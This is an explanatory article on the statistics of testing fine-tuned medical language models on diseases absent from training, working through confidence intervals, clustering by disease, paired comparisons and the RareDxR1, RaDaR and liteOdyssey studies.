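SE(gap) = √(SE(seen)² + SE(unseen)²)

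As an illustration, suppose that a fine-tuned model scores 0.35 on 4,874 notes about seen diseases and 0.28 on 409 notes about unseen ones. The accuracies are invented but close to those of ConfiDx. The standard errors are 0.0068 and 0.0222, which combine to 0.0232, so the gap is

0.07 ± 0.046

or anywhere from 0.024 to 0.116. If the notes are independent of one another, the gap is real, but it could be a quarter of the size of the larger figure.

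In this example, the smaller test set, which contains the notes about unseen diseases, accounts for 91% of the variance (the squared standard error) of the gap. Testing the model on ten times as many notes about seen diseases would only reduce the margin from 0.046 to 0.044, while doubling the notes about unseen diseases would reduce it to 0.034. Researchers who withhold the diseases with the fewest notes therefore get a less precise estimate of the gap.

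Two scores can differ clearly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as many readers do, is a poor test. Suppose the model had scored 0.30 on the unseen diseases. The intervals would be 0.337 to 0.363 for seen diseases and 0.256 to 0.344 for unseen ones, which overlap, but the interval for the gap would be 0.05 ± 0.046, which excludes zero. Checking for overlap amounts to adding the two margins (0.013 + 0.044). The correct margin is the square root of the sum of their squares, because both scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once.

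### Notes on the same disease are not independent

All of these formulas treat each note as independent evidence. But a model's answers on notes about the same disease tend to be right or wrong together, depending on whether it knows how that disease looks in a hospital note or confuses it with another. After 30 notes on one disease, another 30 add little information about how the model does on unseen diseases in general.

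Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. A cluster here is a disease with all its notes. If ρ is 0, success on one note gives no information about success on another note for the same disease, and if ρ is 1, the model gets either all of a disease's notes right or none. With m notes per disease, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

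For a model with an overall accuracy of 0.28, a ρ of 0.1 means that accuracy varies between diseases with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, which is a plausible amount. In the example above, the 4,874 notes cover 12 diseases, an average of 406 notes each, and the 409 notes cover six, an average of 68 each.

| | Seen diseases | Unseen diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 4,874 | 409 |
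| Average notes per disease | 406 | 68 |
| Design effect with ρ = 0.1 | 41.5 | 7.7 |
| Equivalent number of independent notes | 117 | 53 |

The margin on the gap grows from 0.046 to about 0.15, so the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.22 and includes zero. A ρ of only 0.014, which corresponds to accuracies that vary between diseases by five or six points, is enough to bring zero inside the interval. The formula assumes that every disease has the same number of notes, and uneven numbers usually make the design effect larger.

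Nobody has published ρ for ConfiDx, so 0.1 is an assumption. Other language-model tests suggest that it isn't an extreme one. Miller calculates the standard error from the answers themselves, without choosing a ρ:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p)

where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same cluster. A pair with two right or two wrong answers increases the total, and a pair with one of each reduces it. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, and on RACE-H, another reading test, only from 0.46 to 0.51. Given the number of questions and clusters in each test, these increases correspond to a ρ of very roughly 0.5,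 0.3 and 0.1. Passages aren't diseases, but the mechanism is the same.

The right interval depends on the claim. If a hospital wants to know how a model will do on further patients with exactly these six diseases, only the patients could have been different, and ±0.046 is a fair margin. If the claim is about diseases absent from the training data in general, the six are only a sample of those diseases, and the wider margin of ±0.15 is the right one. Zhou and colleagues make the general claim, as does nearly every paper with such a test.

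### Resampling by disease

The bootstrap can account for the clusters by resampling whole diseases instead of single notes. For the ConfiDx test sets, each resample would draw, with replacement, six diseases from the six unseen ones and 12 from the 12 seen ones, include all of a disease's notes each time it is drawn, and calculate the gap. The spread of the gaps then includes the differences between diseases, with no need to assume a value for ρ.

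In *Bridging the Domain Divide*, Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026) had models label 5,352 lines from 100 obstetric notes. They calculated their confidence intervals over the notes, since lines from one note resemble each other. A test on unseen diseases can apply the same idea one level up by calculating the interval over diseases.

Six diseases, however, are very few for the bootstrap. Ignoring order, there are only 462 distinct ways to draw six diseases from six with replacement, and about a third of all redraws leave out any given disease. More redraws don't help, because they only repeat the same 462 combinations. The intervals also tend to be too narrow, because a sample of six often includes no very easy or very hard diseases, and the bootstrap can only redraw diseases that are in the sample. If the accuracies of the diseases follow a bell curve and each disease counts equally,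 the interval is about 30% shorter than the standard one for six measurements and contains the true value about 87% of the time instead of 95%.

Economists have the same difficulty when they study, for example, a policy that only a few states adopted. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that standard tests that correct for clustering can still produce too many false positives when there are between five and thirty clusters. The six unseen and 12 seen diseases both fall in that range. They propose a bootstrap that divides each redraw's result by its own standard error before taking percentiles. This helps in many settings, but such corrections can also fail when one of the two groups has only a few clusters.

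In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian model was the only method that gave reliable intervals for clustered questions at every sample size. A Bayesian model starts from a stated assumption about the likely values, called the prior, and updates it with the data. Theirs gives each cluster its own accuracy and estimates how widely these accuracies vary. It would suit a test on unseen diseases, but with six diseases the estimate depends noticeably on the prior, so researchers would have to report how the estimate changes under other reasonable priors.

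No statistical method fully makes up for a shortage of diseases. With ρ at 0.1, notes on six diseases can never provide more information than 60 independent notes, however many notes each disease has. Under the same assumptions, researchers would need about 100 seen and 100 unseen diseases, with 20 notes each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.07. The 2,000 notes about unseen diseases would be fewer than half the number in ConfiDx's ordinary test set, but they would cover many more diseases.

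### Two models on the same notes

The comparison between seen and unseen diseases has to be unpaired, because no note can belong to both groups. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is easier, because both can diagnose the same notes. Researchers can then use a paired comparison, which compares the two models' answers note by note and so cancels out the difficulty of notes that are hard for every model.

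In a paired bootstrap, researchers redraw the notes as before but keep both models' answers to each note together, and calculate the difference in accuracy on every redraw. McNemar's test does the same job with two counts. Let b be the number of notes that only the fine-tuned model gets right, and c the number that only the base model gets right. Notes that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If fine-tuning made no difference, b and c should be about equal, and the test measures how far apart they are:

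(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. When b + c is small, an exact version based on coin-flip probabilities is safer.

In the earlier hypothetical test, the fine-tuned model got 20 of the 50 unseen cases right and the base model got 15. Suppose that only the fine-tuned model was right in 8 cases (b) and only the base model was right in 3 (c). McNemar's statistic is then 25/11, or 2.3, so the gain of 10 points could be chance. The margin of error on the gain is ±13 points because both models diagnosed the same patients. It would be ±19 points if they had diagnosed different patients.

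Pairing would also have helped readers of the ConfiDx paper. BioLLaMA-70B's gain on the unseen diseases was between 0.058 and 0.078. Only an unpaired margin can be calculated from the published scores. It is ±0.057 if the notes are independent, so at the low end of that range the interval only just excludes zero. A paired margin would probably be narrower, but it requires b and c, which the paper doesn't give. Neither margin accounts for clustering by disease. Pairing removes the effect of some diseases being harder than others, but fine-tuning may still help more with some diseases than with others, so a paired bootstrap should still redraw whole diseases.

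When several language models are compared, one pair will differ significantly by chance if there are enough pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares any number of language models with a single statistical model that includes a separate effect for each question or cluster. In a test of six open models on 1,497 exam questions from 14 subjects, claims that one model ranked above another held up only when the analysis used both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

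### The difference between two gains

The part of the gap that could come from the absence of training cases, the gain on seen diseases minus the gain on unseen ones, is what economists call a difference-in-differences:

D = (F(seen) − B(seen)) − (F(unseen) − B(unseen))

where F is the accuracy of the fine-tuned model and B that of its base model. Each gain is a paired comparison, and the two gains come from different notes, so the standard error of D is

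SE(D) = √(SE(gain on seen)² + SE(gain on unseen)²)

In the hypothetical test, D is 20 − 10, or 10 points. Suppose that on the 200 seen cases b is 56 and c is 16. McNemar's statistic is then 22, so the gain on seen diseases is clearly significant, while the gain on unseen diseases isn't. But D is 10 ± 15 points, so the two gains might be equal. The results therefore don't show that fine-tuning helps only with seen diseases, because the test on unseen diseases was too small to establish whether there was a gain.

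For BioLLaMA-70B, the gain was at least 0.135 on the seen diseases and at most 0.078 on the unseen ones, so the difference, D, was at least 0.057. The unpaired margin of error, which treats all notes as independent, is about ±0.06. Pairing would reduce this margin, but accounting for differences between diseases would increase it, probably by more. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped less with the withheld diseases, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish this for unseen diseases in general.

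Even a precise value of D would rest on the assumption that the model would have gained as much on the unseen diseases as on the seen ones if they had been in the training data. This is reasonable when the withheld diseases are chosen at random, but the ConfiDx team withheld the ones with few notes. D also depends on measuring gains in percentage points. A model that starts at 90% can't gain 20 points, so if the two groups start far apart, equal improvements in ability can produce unequal gains. This is less of a worry for BioLLaMA-70B, because its base scores on the two groups were almost equal.

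### Running the model more than once

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can give different diagnoses for the same note on different runs. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Miller separates this from the variation between questions. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

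(variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n

Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Having it answer each question twice then reduces the total variance by a third, and four times reduces it by half. More runs can never reduce the variance by more than two thirds, because the variation between questions remains. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of the answers, just to get steadier scores. Lowering it in effect creates a different model, whose scores can vary more from question to question.

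Running a model ten times on each of 409 notes still gives a sample size of 409, because repeated answers to the same note don't add patients. Researchers should average the ten results for each note before calculating a confidence interval. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* follows the same principle, using 1,000 resamples of complete clinical cases rather than of the individual outputs within a case.

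When a test covers only a handful of unseen diseases, extra test runs barely narrow the margin of error. In the example with six diseases and a ρ of 0.1, the unseen score alone has a margin of ±0.121. Even if half of the variation within each disease came from the model's randomness, and enough runs removed all of it, the margin would only fall to about ±0.117. Fine-tuning adds further randomness, since a second training run with the notes in a different order yields a somewhat different model. Measuring that variation requires training the model several times, because redrawing the test notes doesn't capture it.

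### What authors report

The 2015 version of STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes accuracy estimates with a measure of their precision, such as a 95% confidence interval, among the items to report. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* says that STARD doesn't deal with the problems particular to AI, and describes a plan to produce an extended version, STARD-AI, using expert consensus and a pilot among users. The finished guideline appeared in 2025. The limitations of STARD-AI include its length and its lack of detailed instructions for authors, according to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*.

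TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for medical studies of large language models, with items on the data, the model and prompts, code sharing, and fairness, among other things. It is modular, so a study like *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, which only evaluated existing models, can leave out the items on training data and fine-tuning. A study that withholds diseases from fine-tuning needs those items, because its result means little unless readers know what the training data contained. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that authors often described the data incompletely, often left out details of the model and prompts, and seldom shared code.

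Asking for a confidence interval doesn't specify which kind to give. Zhou and colleagues report 95% intervals and the number and size of the redraws, which is more than many papers do, but their intervals still can't be used to judge the gap. For a test on unseen diseases, authors could solve most of the problem with a short table with one row per disease. Each row would give the number of training notes and test notes, and how many test notes both models got right, only the fine-tuned model got right, only the base model got right, and neither got right. For ConfiDx, the table would have 18 rows. It would reveal no patient's record, and any reader could use it to calculate the gap, the gains and D, and resample them by disease.

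## RareDxR1: accuracy by the number of training cases for each disease

Collections of published case reports cover far more diseases than the six withheld from ConfiDx, and many of these diseases have only one or two reports. When researchers split such a collection into training and test cases, some diseases end up only in the test set. In July 2026, Jiang, Wu and colleagues used such a split to test RareDxR1, a model that diagnoses rare diseases from clinical notes. They scored it separately on diseases with no training cases, fewer than 19, and 19 or more.

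### Facts first, then cases

The notes come from RareArena, a dataset with two tasks that Chen and colleagues built from case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles. In the screening task (49,760 cases of 4,597 diseases), a model has to recognise the disease before any confirmatory test. In the confirmation task (22,901 cases of 3,522 diseases), it gets the complete information, which can include the result of a genetic test. The RareDxR1 team had 22,896 notes, nearly the same number, so it almost certainly used the confirmation task. It trained the model on 20,901 of them and tested it on 1,025. Other studies, such as *DxDirector*, use the same cases only for testing, so ranking their models against one trained on RareArena would be unfair.

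The team first trained RareDxR1 on facts from Orphanet and OMIM about the features and genetic causes of rare diseases. The model then learned from patient cases with written-out reasoning. A teacher model wrote this reasoning by working from each note to a diagnosis, and the team's method turned its failures into better attempts, so doctors didn't have to write any. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model diagnosed cases itself and the training strengthened whatever led to a right answer. The team designed this stage so that the model mastered the task gradually.

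A disease with no training cases is therefore unseen only in the two stages that used patients.

### Accuracy in the three groups

The team compared RareDxR1 with DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model from January 2025 that had none of this extra training. The table gives top-10 recall. Group sizes marked with an asterisk are calculated. They add up to the remaining 973 test cases and reproduce all four published percentages.

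| Training cases for the disease | Test cases | RareDxR1 | DeepSeek-R1 | RareDxR1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 50.00% | 28.85% | 21.2 points |
| Fewer than 19 | 544* | 67.46% | 56.62% | 10.8 points |
| 19 or more | 429* | 88.34% | 65.73% | 22.6 points |

At top-1, RareDxR1 led by 18.0 points on diseases with 19 or more training cases and by 9.6 points on diseases with none.

RareDxR1's top-10 recall is 38 points lower on diseases with no training cases than on those with 19 or more. It would be easy to blame the missing cases. But DeepSeek-R1 didn't train on the cases of any group, so on that explanation it should have scored about the same in all three, and it fell by 37 points. The gap splits up like the one in the earlier hypothetical test:

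38.34 = 36.88 + 1.46

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy falls by 36.88 points between these two groups, and RareDxR1's lead over it shrinks by 1.46 points. Most of RareDxR1's fall must therefore have a cause other than missing fine-tuning cases.

Thin coverage in pretraining is a likely confounder. A disease's count in RareArena reflects how many case reports doctors have published about it, and language models are pretrained on the same kind of article. The pretraining text therefore probably contains little about a disease that has no training cases. Counts from hospital notes would be less correlated with pretraining coverage. For clinical jargon, *Diagnosing our datasets* found a correlation of only 0.15 between how often terms occur in the hospital notes of MIMIC-IV and in a large pretraining collection.

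Models without rare-disease training also do worse on rarer diseases in other data. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, a separate team (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave models lists of findings from 2,000 patients and grouped the patients by how common their disease is. Eight small open models named the right disease first in about 40% of cases where the disease affects at least one person in 100,000, and in under 5% where it is rarer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model from 2026, reached 18.6% on the rarer diseases, or 22.4% with reasoning switched on.

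A few diseases with many patients exaggerate that fall. When every disease counted equally, accuracy fell by a factor of between two and six. Jiang, Fu and colleagues also compared diseases that occur about equally often in text, and the gap hardly changed. This would suggest that the gap isn't due to some diseases appearing less often in the pretraining data, but they had too few matched pairs to settle it.

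The middle group in the RareDxR1 test covers diseases with at least one but fewer than 19 training cases. It has about ten times as many test cases as the group with no training cases, so its scores are much more reliable. Accuracy was lower in this group than for diseases with 19 or more training cases, by 9.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 points for RareDxR1. The 11.8-point difference, more than half of RareDxR1's drop, is therefore associated with the number of training cases.

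RareDxR1's lead is 21.2 points on diseases with no training cases and 10.8 points in the middle group. If each extra training case helped a little, the lead would be smallest on diseases with none. The simplest explanation is that chance inflated the lead on the 52 test cases of those diseases.

DeepSeek-R1 is also an imperfect stand-in for RareDxR1's base model. It has 671 billion weights, while the version of RareDxR1 that the team tested on other tasks has 14 billion and started from a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Small models tend to be less accurate about rarely mentioned things, so RareDxR1's base model may have scored below 28.85% on diseases with no training cases. If so, the extra training added more than 21 points.

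### How much 52 cases can establish

RareDxR1 included the right disease in its ten suggestions for 26 of the 52 cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 15. The Wilson intervals are about 37% to 63% for RareDxR1 and 18% to 42% for DeepSeek-R1. They overlap a little, but a proper comparison would be paired, which requires each model's result on each case.

RareDxR1 was right on 11 more cases than DeepSeek-R1, so if only DeepSeek-R1 was right on c cases, only RareDxR1 was right on c + 11. By the exact McNemar test, the lead is significant at the 5% level if c is 7 or less. If the two models' successes were unrelated, c would be around 7 or 8. But some notes are easy for every model, which makes c smaller, so the lead is probably real.

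The top-1 result is much weaker. RareDxR1's lead of 9.6 points is five cases out of 52, which is too small to reach significance on this test. Even if DeepSeek-R1 was never right where RareDxR1 was wrong, a split at least as lopsided as five to zero would occur by chance one time in 16.

It is even harder to tell whether the lead is smaller on diseases with no training cases. At top-10 the lead shrinks by 1.5 points, with an unpaired margin of about ±19 points, so the true lead on these diseases could be as large as on well-covered ones or nearly zero. At top-1 it roughly halves, but the remaining lead is those five cases.

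Both patterns could plausibly be real. A description of a disease may be enough for a model to include it in a list of ten diagnoses, while training on real patient cases may teach the model when to rank it first. The data only weakly support this explanation.

The evidence for the fall itself is stronger. DeepSeek-R1's 37 points have a margin of error of about ±13 points if the cases are independent, and the 52 cases probably are close to independent. If the team divided the notes at random, about 4.5% went into the test set, and a disease with two notes would have both in that set only about once in 500 times. Nearly all of the 52 cases must then be the only note on their disease, so they cover about 50 diseases, compared with six in the ConfiDx test.

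### A disease with no cases can still have a description

The RareDxR1 test removes patients with a disease from the training data but leaves in facts about the disease. Those facts can be very useful even without patient cases to train on. Jiang, Fu and colleagues also tested a simple program that compares a patient's findings with the profiles of 8,553 diseases in OMIM. For diseases affecting fewer than one person in 100,000, it ranked the correct disease first in 25.6% of cases. None of the language models did better, though the program's lead over the best three could be due to chance.

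*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* reports a similar effect from letting its model, RareSeek-R1, look facts up. Given 5,213 cases as lists of findings, the model named the right disease first in 21.0% of them. With retrieval from a database linking diseases, findings, genes and gene variants, this rose to 41.4%, without training on more patients. Part of this gain may be circular, because curated databases draw on published reports, perhaps including those the test patients came from.

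Knowledge of genes may matter even more for RareDxR1, because a confirmation note can include the mutated gene. On the same 5,213 cases, RareSeek-R1 without retrieval got 47.9% right from the gene variants alone, more than twice its score from the findings. If a model has memorised which gene causes which disease, it can use one line of the note to identify a disease that was absent from its training cases, and it hardly needs to weigh the symptoms.

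Some diseases lack even a usable description. In *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) found that only 4,281 of the 10,892 diseases in Orphanet have a list of typical findings, compared with 8,363 of 8,669 in OMIM.

Groza and colleagues then asked six general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the typical findings of each Orphanet disease. They scored each answer against the curated list by dividing the number of findings on both lists by the number on either. The median score was below 0.10 for every model. Two lists of 15 findings with a score that low share at most two. The models did better on genes, where GPT-4o and Claude recalled over 60% of the curated links.

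The low overlap understates how much the models had learned, because many of their answers were close to a curated finding without matching it. When Groza and colleagues put the models' lists into a program that ranks diseases for a patient, it did almost as well as with the curated lists. A general model's description of a rare disease is often imprecise but still accurate enough to help guide a diagnosis.

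So the 52 cases could include diseases that the training facts describe fully, diseases for which they give little more than a gene, and diseases for which they give neither. Scoring these groups separately would show more about performance on unseen diseases than the combined 50% does, though each score would be based on very few cases.

### Whether RareDxR1 learned a general logic of diagnosis

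The RareDxR1 paper concludes that its model learned a general logic of diagnosis. Memorised patients can't explain the 26 correct answers, since the model had trained on no patients with those diseases. But memorised facts can explain them, and so can three less interesting advantages that RareDxR1 had over DeepSeek-R1. It had trained on thousands of RareArena notes, learned that the answer is always a rare disease, and been shown the official disease names that the grading looks for.

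The team's tests on other tasks are more direct evidence about the claim. DiagnosisArena consists of notes about common diseases, which RareDxR1's special training didn't cover. RareDxR1 scored 35.73% on it, and its base model scored 27.76%. Facts about rare diseases can't explain the eight-point improvement, so the model seems to have gained something general, though it may only be skill at getting from a long note to a diagnosis.

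But DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.57% on the same test. On RareBench, which describes patients with rare diseases by lists of findings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.92% and RareDxR1 scored 37.00%. If better diagnostic reasoning had produced the 21-point lead on unseen diseases, RareDxR1 should have been ahead on these tests too. Knowledge of rare diseases and their names should also have helped on RareBench, so the form of the RareArena notes, or the genetic results in them, may explain much of the lead.

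Two more training runs would help decide this. One would leave out the facts, and the model would then be tested on the same 52 cases. The other would include the facts for a random half of the diseases with no training cases and leave them out for the rest.

RareSeek-R1's results can't replace these runs, though its training method looks similar. Its developers report that adding knowledge raised accuracy on internal records by an average of 11.8% across several models, and that training on written-out reasoning added another 9.5%. But about three quarters of the texts in the knowledge stage describe real or synthetic patients, so that stage didn't teach facts alone. The internal test also doesn't cover unseen diseases. The developers describe it as 4,306 records covering 75 diseases "that were not used in model training", which almost certainly refers to the records, not the diseases.

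### RaDaR and synthetic patients

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, built a larger test from RareArena in June 2026. Their model, RaDaR, has 32 billion weights, and their lead author also led the work on RareArena. They put up to three cases of each disease in the test set, so diseases with three or fewer cases had no real patients left for training. The test has 12,938 cases of 3,727 diseases.

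Many of these diseases did have synthetic training cases. Where Orphanet lists a disease's typical findings, software picked some at random, favouring the frequent ones. It then made a few vaguer, swapped in some from similar diseases and dropped others. GPT-4o wrote a patient's story from the resulting list without being told the disease, then was given the name and corrected any mistakes. This produced up to 30 stories per disease and 104,666 synthetic cases in total, used alongside 49,170 real ones.

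The team could not make synthetic cases for diseases that have no findings listed in Orphanet. The diseases with three or fewer reports therefore include some with only synthetic training cases and some with no training cases. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases were missing from the training data.

In the screening task, RaDaR's five suggestions included the right disease in 42.53% of cases, compared with 38.40% for gpt-oss-120b and 35.52% for DeepSeek-R1. Its lead over the next-best model was 1.07 points for diseases that affect one to five people in 10,000 and 6.90 points for those that affect about one in a million. If only real training cases mattered, the lead should have been smaller for the rarest diseases. But the synthetic cases targeted those diseases, so the result is stronger evidence that synthetic cases help than that the model can reason about diseases with no training cases. In the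 confirmation task, RaDaR had the highest overall score, 70.34%, but it didn't lead in every prevalence group.

Scores on RareArena are hard to compare between studies because the grading differs. In RareArena's own evaluation, GPT-4o reached 85.9% on the confirmation task when allowed five suggestions, while DeepSeek-R1's results in the RareDxR1 test work out to about 59% with ten suggestions. RareArena's scale gives some credit for naming a broader category of disease. Chen and colleagues restricted this credit to categories with fewer than ten diseases, while RareDxR1 checks for the disease's name or a synonym.

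To measure what the synthetic cases contributed, Chen and colleagues trained versions of a smaller, 14-billion-weight model on real cases, synthetic cases or both. Adding the synthetic cases raised accuracy by 7.31 points for diseases with no real training cases. This is better evidence about the effect of missing cases than a comparison between groups of diseases, because only the training changes, not the diseases or the test patients.

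The seven-point gain is much smaller than the 37-point fall, but the two aren't directly comparable. Only some of these diseases received synthetic cases, which lowers the average gain, and the model may learn less from a synthetic case than from a real one. But some of the gain may come from having more training material in general, since accuracy also rose, though by less, for diseases that already had real cases.

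The version trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.08% overall, against 37.58% for the version trained only on real ones. The test set favours synthetic training cases because it has at most three cases of each disease, so overall accuracy depends heavily on how many diseases a model covers. The real cases cover very few of the rarest diseases. Among diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, 3.5% had a real training case, and adding synthetic cases raised the share with any training case to 32.84%.

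Having any synthetic cases for a disease mattered more than how many there were. Between 1 and 30 cases per disease, performance grew roughly in proportion to n^0.082, where n is the number of cases. Doubling n thus improved the score by about 6%, and going from one case to 30 improved it by about a third.

The version trained only on synthetic cases also provides the study's cleanest test of unseen diseases. It was trained on no real patients, so any disease for which the team could not write synthetic cases was absent from its fine-tuning cases. Accuracy on these diseases was lower than on the others but significantly higher than the base model's, so training on cases of other diseases evidently helped. Without a control for answer format and naming, the size of the gain can't be attributed to reasoning.

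Chen and colleagues caution that their models' pretraining data may include some of the test cases, since RareArena comes from public articles. They used rephrased notes to reduce the risk and added tests on unpublished hospital records. The RareDxR1 test has the same weakness, which is greatest for diseases with no training cases. If a disease has only one published report, the test patient may be the only patient with that disease in the model's pretraining data.

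## liteOdyssey: a written diagnostic procedure tested on 679 diseases outside its development

Training on patient data changed the weights of ConfiDx, RareDxR1 and RaDaR. Nguyen and colleagues, based mainly at Vanderbilt University, instead wrote a procedure for diagnosing rare genetic diseases and gave it to an existing language model, whose weights they did not change, along with tools for searching medical databases. They revised the procedure when the model failed. They developed this system, liteOdyssey, on 50 patients with 43 diseases and tested it on 679 other diseases.

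An unseen disease in this test is one that none of the 50 patients had. Pretraining text and the databases may both describe it.

### How failures changed the procedure

The first version of the procedure described how an expert usually works. In each round, GPT-5.4 followed the procedure for all 50 patients without seeing the answers. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, then looked for the step where the reasoning had gone wrong and proposed a change to the text. A clinician accepted the change only if it was medically sound, not just tailored to these cases, and if a rerun of all 50 cases showed no loss of accuracy. When a tool had returned poor evidence, the team changed the tool. Of the 42 rounds, 17 changed the system. The team froze the procedure after at least ten rounds without improvement.

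The final text tells the model to start from the patient's two or three most distinctive findings and guess a family of diseases. The model then searches for candidate genes, checks how well established each gene's link to disease is, and reads about the diseases that the best candidates cause. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, or some findings remain unexplained, it searches the literature. Before answering, it must compare its first and second choices and decide which better explains all of the patient's findings.

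It has five tools for this, none of which returns a diagnosis. One uses Monarch, a database that links clinical findings to genes, and another looks up diseases in OMIM. A third uses ClinGen, where experts rate the evidence that a gene causes a disease, and a fourth uses gnomAD to check how well people tolerate damage to a gene. The fifth retrieves article abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical literature.

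The Monarch tool ranks genes by how specific the matching findings are. Each finding has a weight of one divided by the number of genes associated with it. In the procedure's example, piezogenic papules (small bumps of fat on the heel) have three associated genes and seizures have more than 400, so a gene gets 1/3 of a point for matching the papules and less than 1/400 for matching seizures.

The baseline is the same model given the same findings but no procedure, tools or outside information. One patient had a thickened skull, enlarged parts of the vertebrae, short fingers, stiff joints and hearing loss. The baseline suggested several better-known bone disorders. With the procedure and tools, the model found that the gene SMAD4 matched 11 of the findings, looked up the diseases it causes and correctly ranked Myhre syndrome first.

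The procedure can also replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. For a patient with Nijmegen breakage syndrome, the base model was right, but liteOdyssey chose a very similar disease after a literature search. The paper reports that such errors occurred in 1.4% to 2.4% of cases, but it also counts 85 of them, which would be 6.8% of the 1,243 public test cases. In 70 of the 85, liteOdyssey reported low or moderate confidence. That would be a useful warning only if it was usually more confident when it was right, and the paper doesn't report its confidence for correct diagnoses.

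### The score on the 679 diseases

The test cases come from two public collections of published patients. LIRICAL has 370 cases of 252 diseases and supplied the 50 development cases. The other 873 come from PhenoPacket Store, which *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets* (Danis, Bamshad and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a resource for testing diagnostic software. Its curators describe each published patient with a list of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for clinical findings. The two collections cover 722 diseases, of which 679 never appeared in development.

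Over all 1,243 cases, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first in 59.3% and the base model in 26.5%. For the 679 unseen diseases, Nguyen and colleagues report 59.0% and 25.9%. The gain is about 33 points in both sets.

The second pair of figures, 59.0% and 25.9%, seems to include a few cases of diseases used in development. Subtracting the development cases from the totals gives exactly these percentages, with 704 correct answers out of 1,193 for liteOdyssey and about 309 for the base model. But those 1,193 cases include other patients with at least 12 of the development diseases. Their effect can't be large, because even if 50 of the cases had development diseases and the gain on them was twice the average, the gain on the rest would still be about 32 points.

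The agreement between the two gains is also unsurprising, because 96% of all the cases were held out. Comparing the development cases with the held-out ones from the same collection is more informative. The first row below is calculated by subtraction.

| LIRICAL cases | Base model | liteOdyssey | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 used in development | 21 (42.0%) | 33 (66.0%) | 24.0 points |
| 320 held out | 109 (34.1%) | 184 (57.5%) | 23.4 points |

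liteOdyssey did 8.5 points better on the development cases, but the base model already did 7.9 points better on them. Only 0.6 points could come from having developed the procedure on those patients. The gain on 50 cases has a margin of error of at least ±12 points, so this doesn't rule out some overfitting, but there is no sign of it.

The test is also much less sensitive to the choice of diseases than the ConfiDx test. With an average of about 1.7 cases per disease and the ρ of 0.1 assumed earlier, the design effect is about 1.07, compared with 7.7 for the six diseases withheld from ConfiDx. The 33-point gain has a margin of error of roughly ±3 points.

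### What the new diseases rule out

The gain did not shrink on diseases outside development, which counts against the explanation that 42 rounds of revision had filled the text with answers for the 43 development diseases. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the gain should have shrunk if the procedure merely steered the model toward knowledge it already had. But GPT-5.4's pretraining data included the outside diseases too, so a procedure that only improved recall could help equally with both groups.

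The team also checked for shared genes. The 679 unseen diseases have 619 causal genes, and only five of these are among the 46 causal genes in the development set. Those five cause different diseases in the two sets. The procedure therefore can't have done well by favouring a few genes from the development set.

But one condition can have many genetic forms, each with its own gene and OMIM number. Cornelia de Lange syndrome types 1 and 3 involve different genes, though the patients look much alike. If one type was used in development and another in the test, the second would count as an unseen disease with an unseen gene. The final procedure includes a warning about one such family, Joubert syndrome, against choosing the gene CEP290 over ARMC9. Grouping related types before splitting the diseases would give a stricter test.

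The procedure also names diseases as examples, including Angelman syndrome and the pigment disorders Waardenburg and Tietz syndromes. A disease named this way still counts as unseen if no development patient had it. There are few such examples among the 679 diseases, so their effect on the total should be small.

### Separating the procedure from the searching

To find out where the gain came from, the team ran GPT-5.4 in four ways. The first was the base model, and the second used a longer prompt that GPT-5.5 had written and improved. The third added access to the databases the team had selected during development, but not the procedure. The fourth was the full system. The table gives top-1 recall, scored by exact OMIM number. In "unmapped" cases, the team couldn't link the disease to an Orphanet entry. The extension is a broader sample.

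| Version | LIRICAL (370 cases) | PhenoPacket Store, unmapped (150) | PhenoPacket Store, extension (573) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| Better prompt | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| Better prompt and databases | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| Full liteOdyssey | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

The better prompt hardly helped. Across all 1,093 cases, database access added about 26.5 points and the written procedure, which Nguyen and colleagues call the policy, added another 11.9. The procedure brought the largest gain in LIRICAL and the unmapped cases. In the extension, which has more than half of the cases, database access added 38.6 points and the procedure 7.7, so the paper's claim that the policy brought the largest gain does not hold there.

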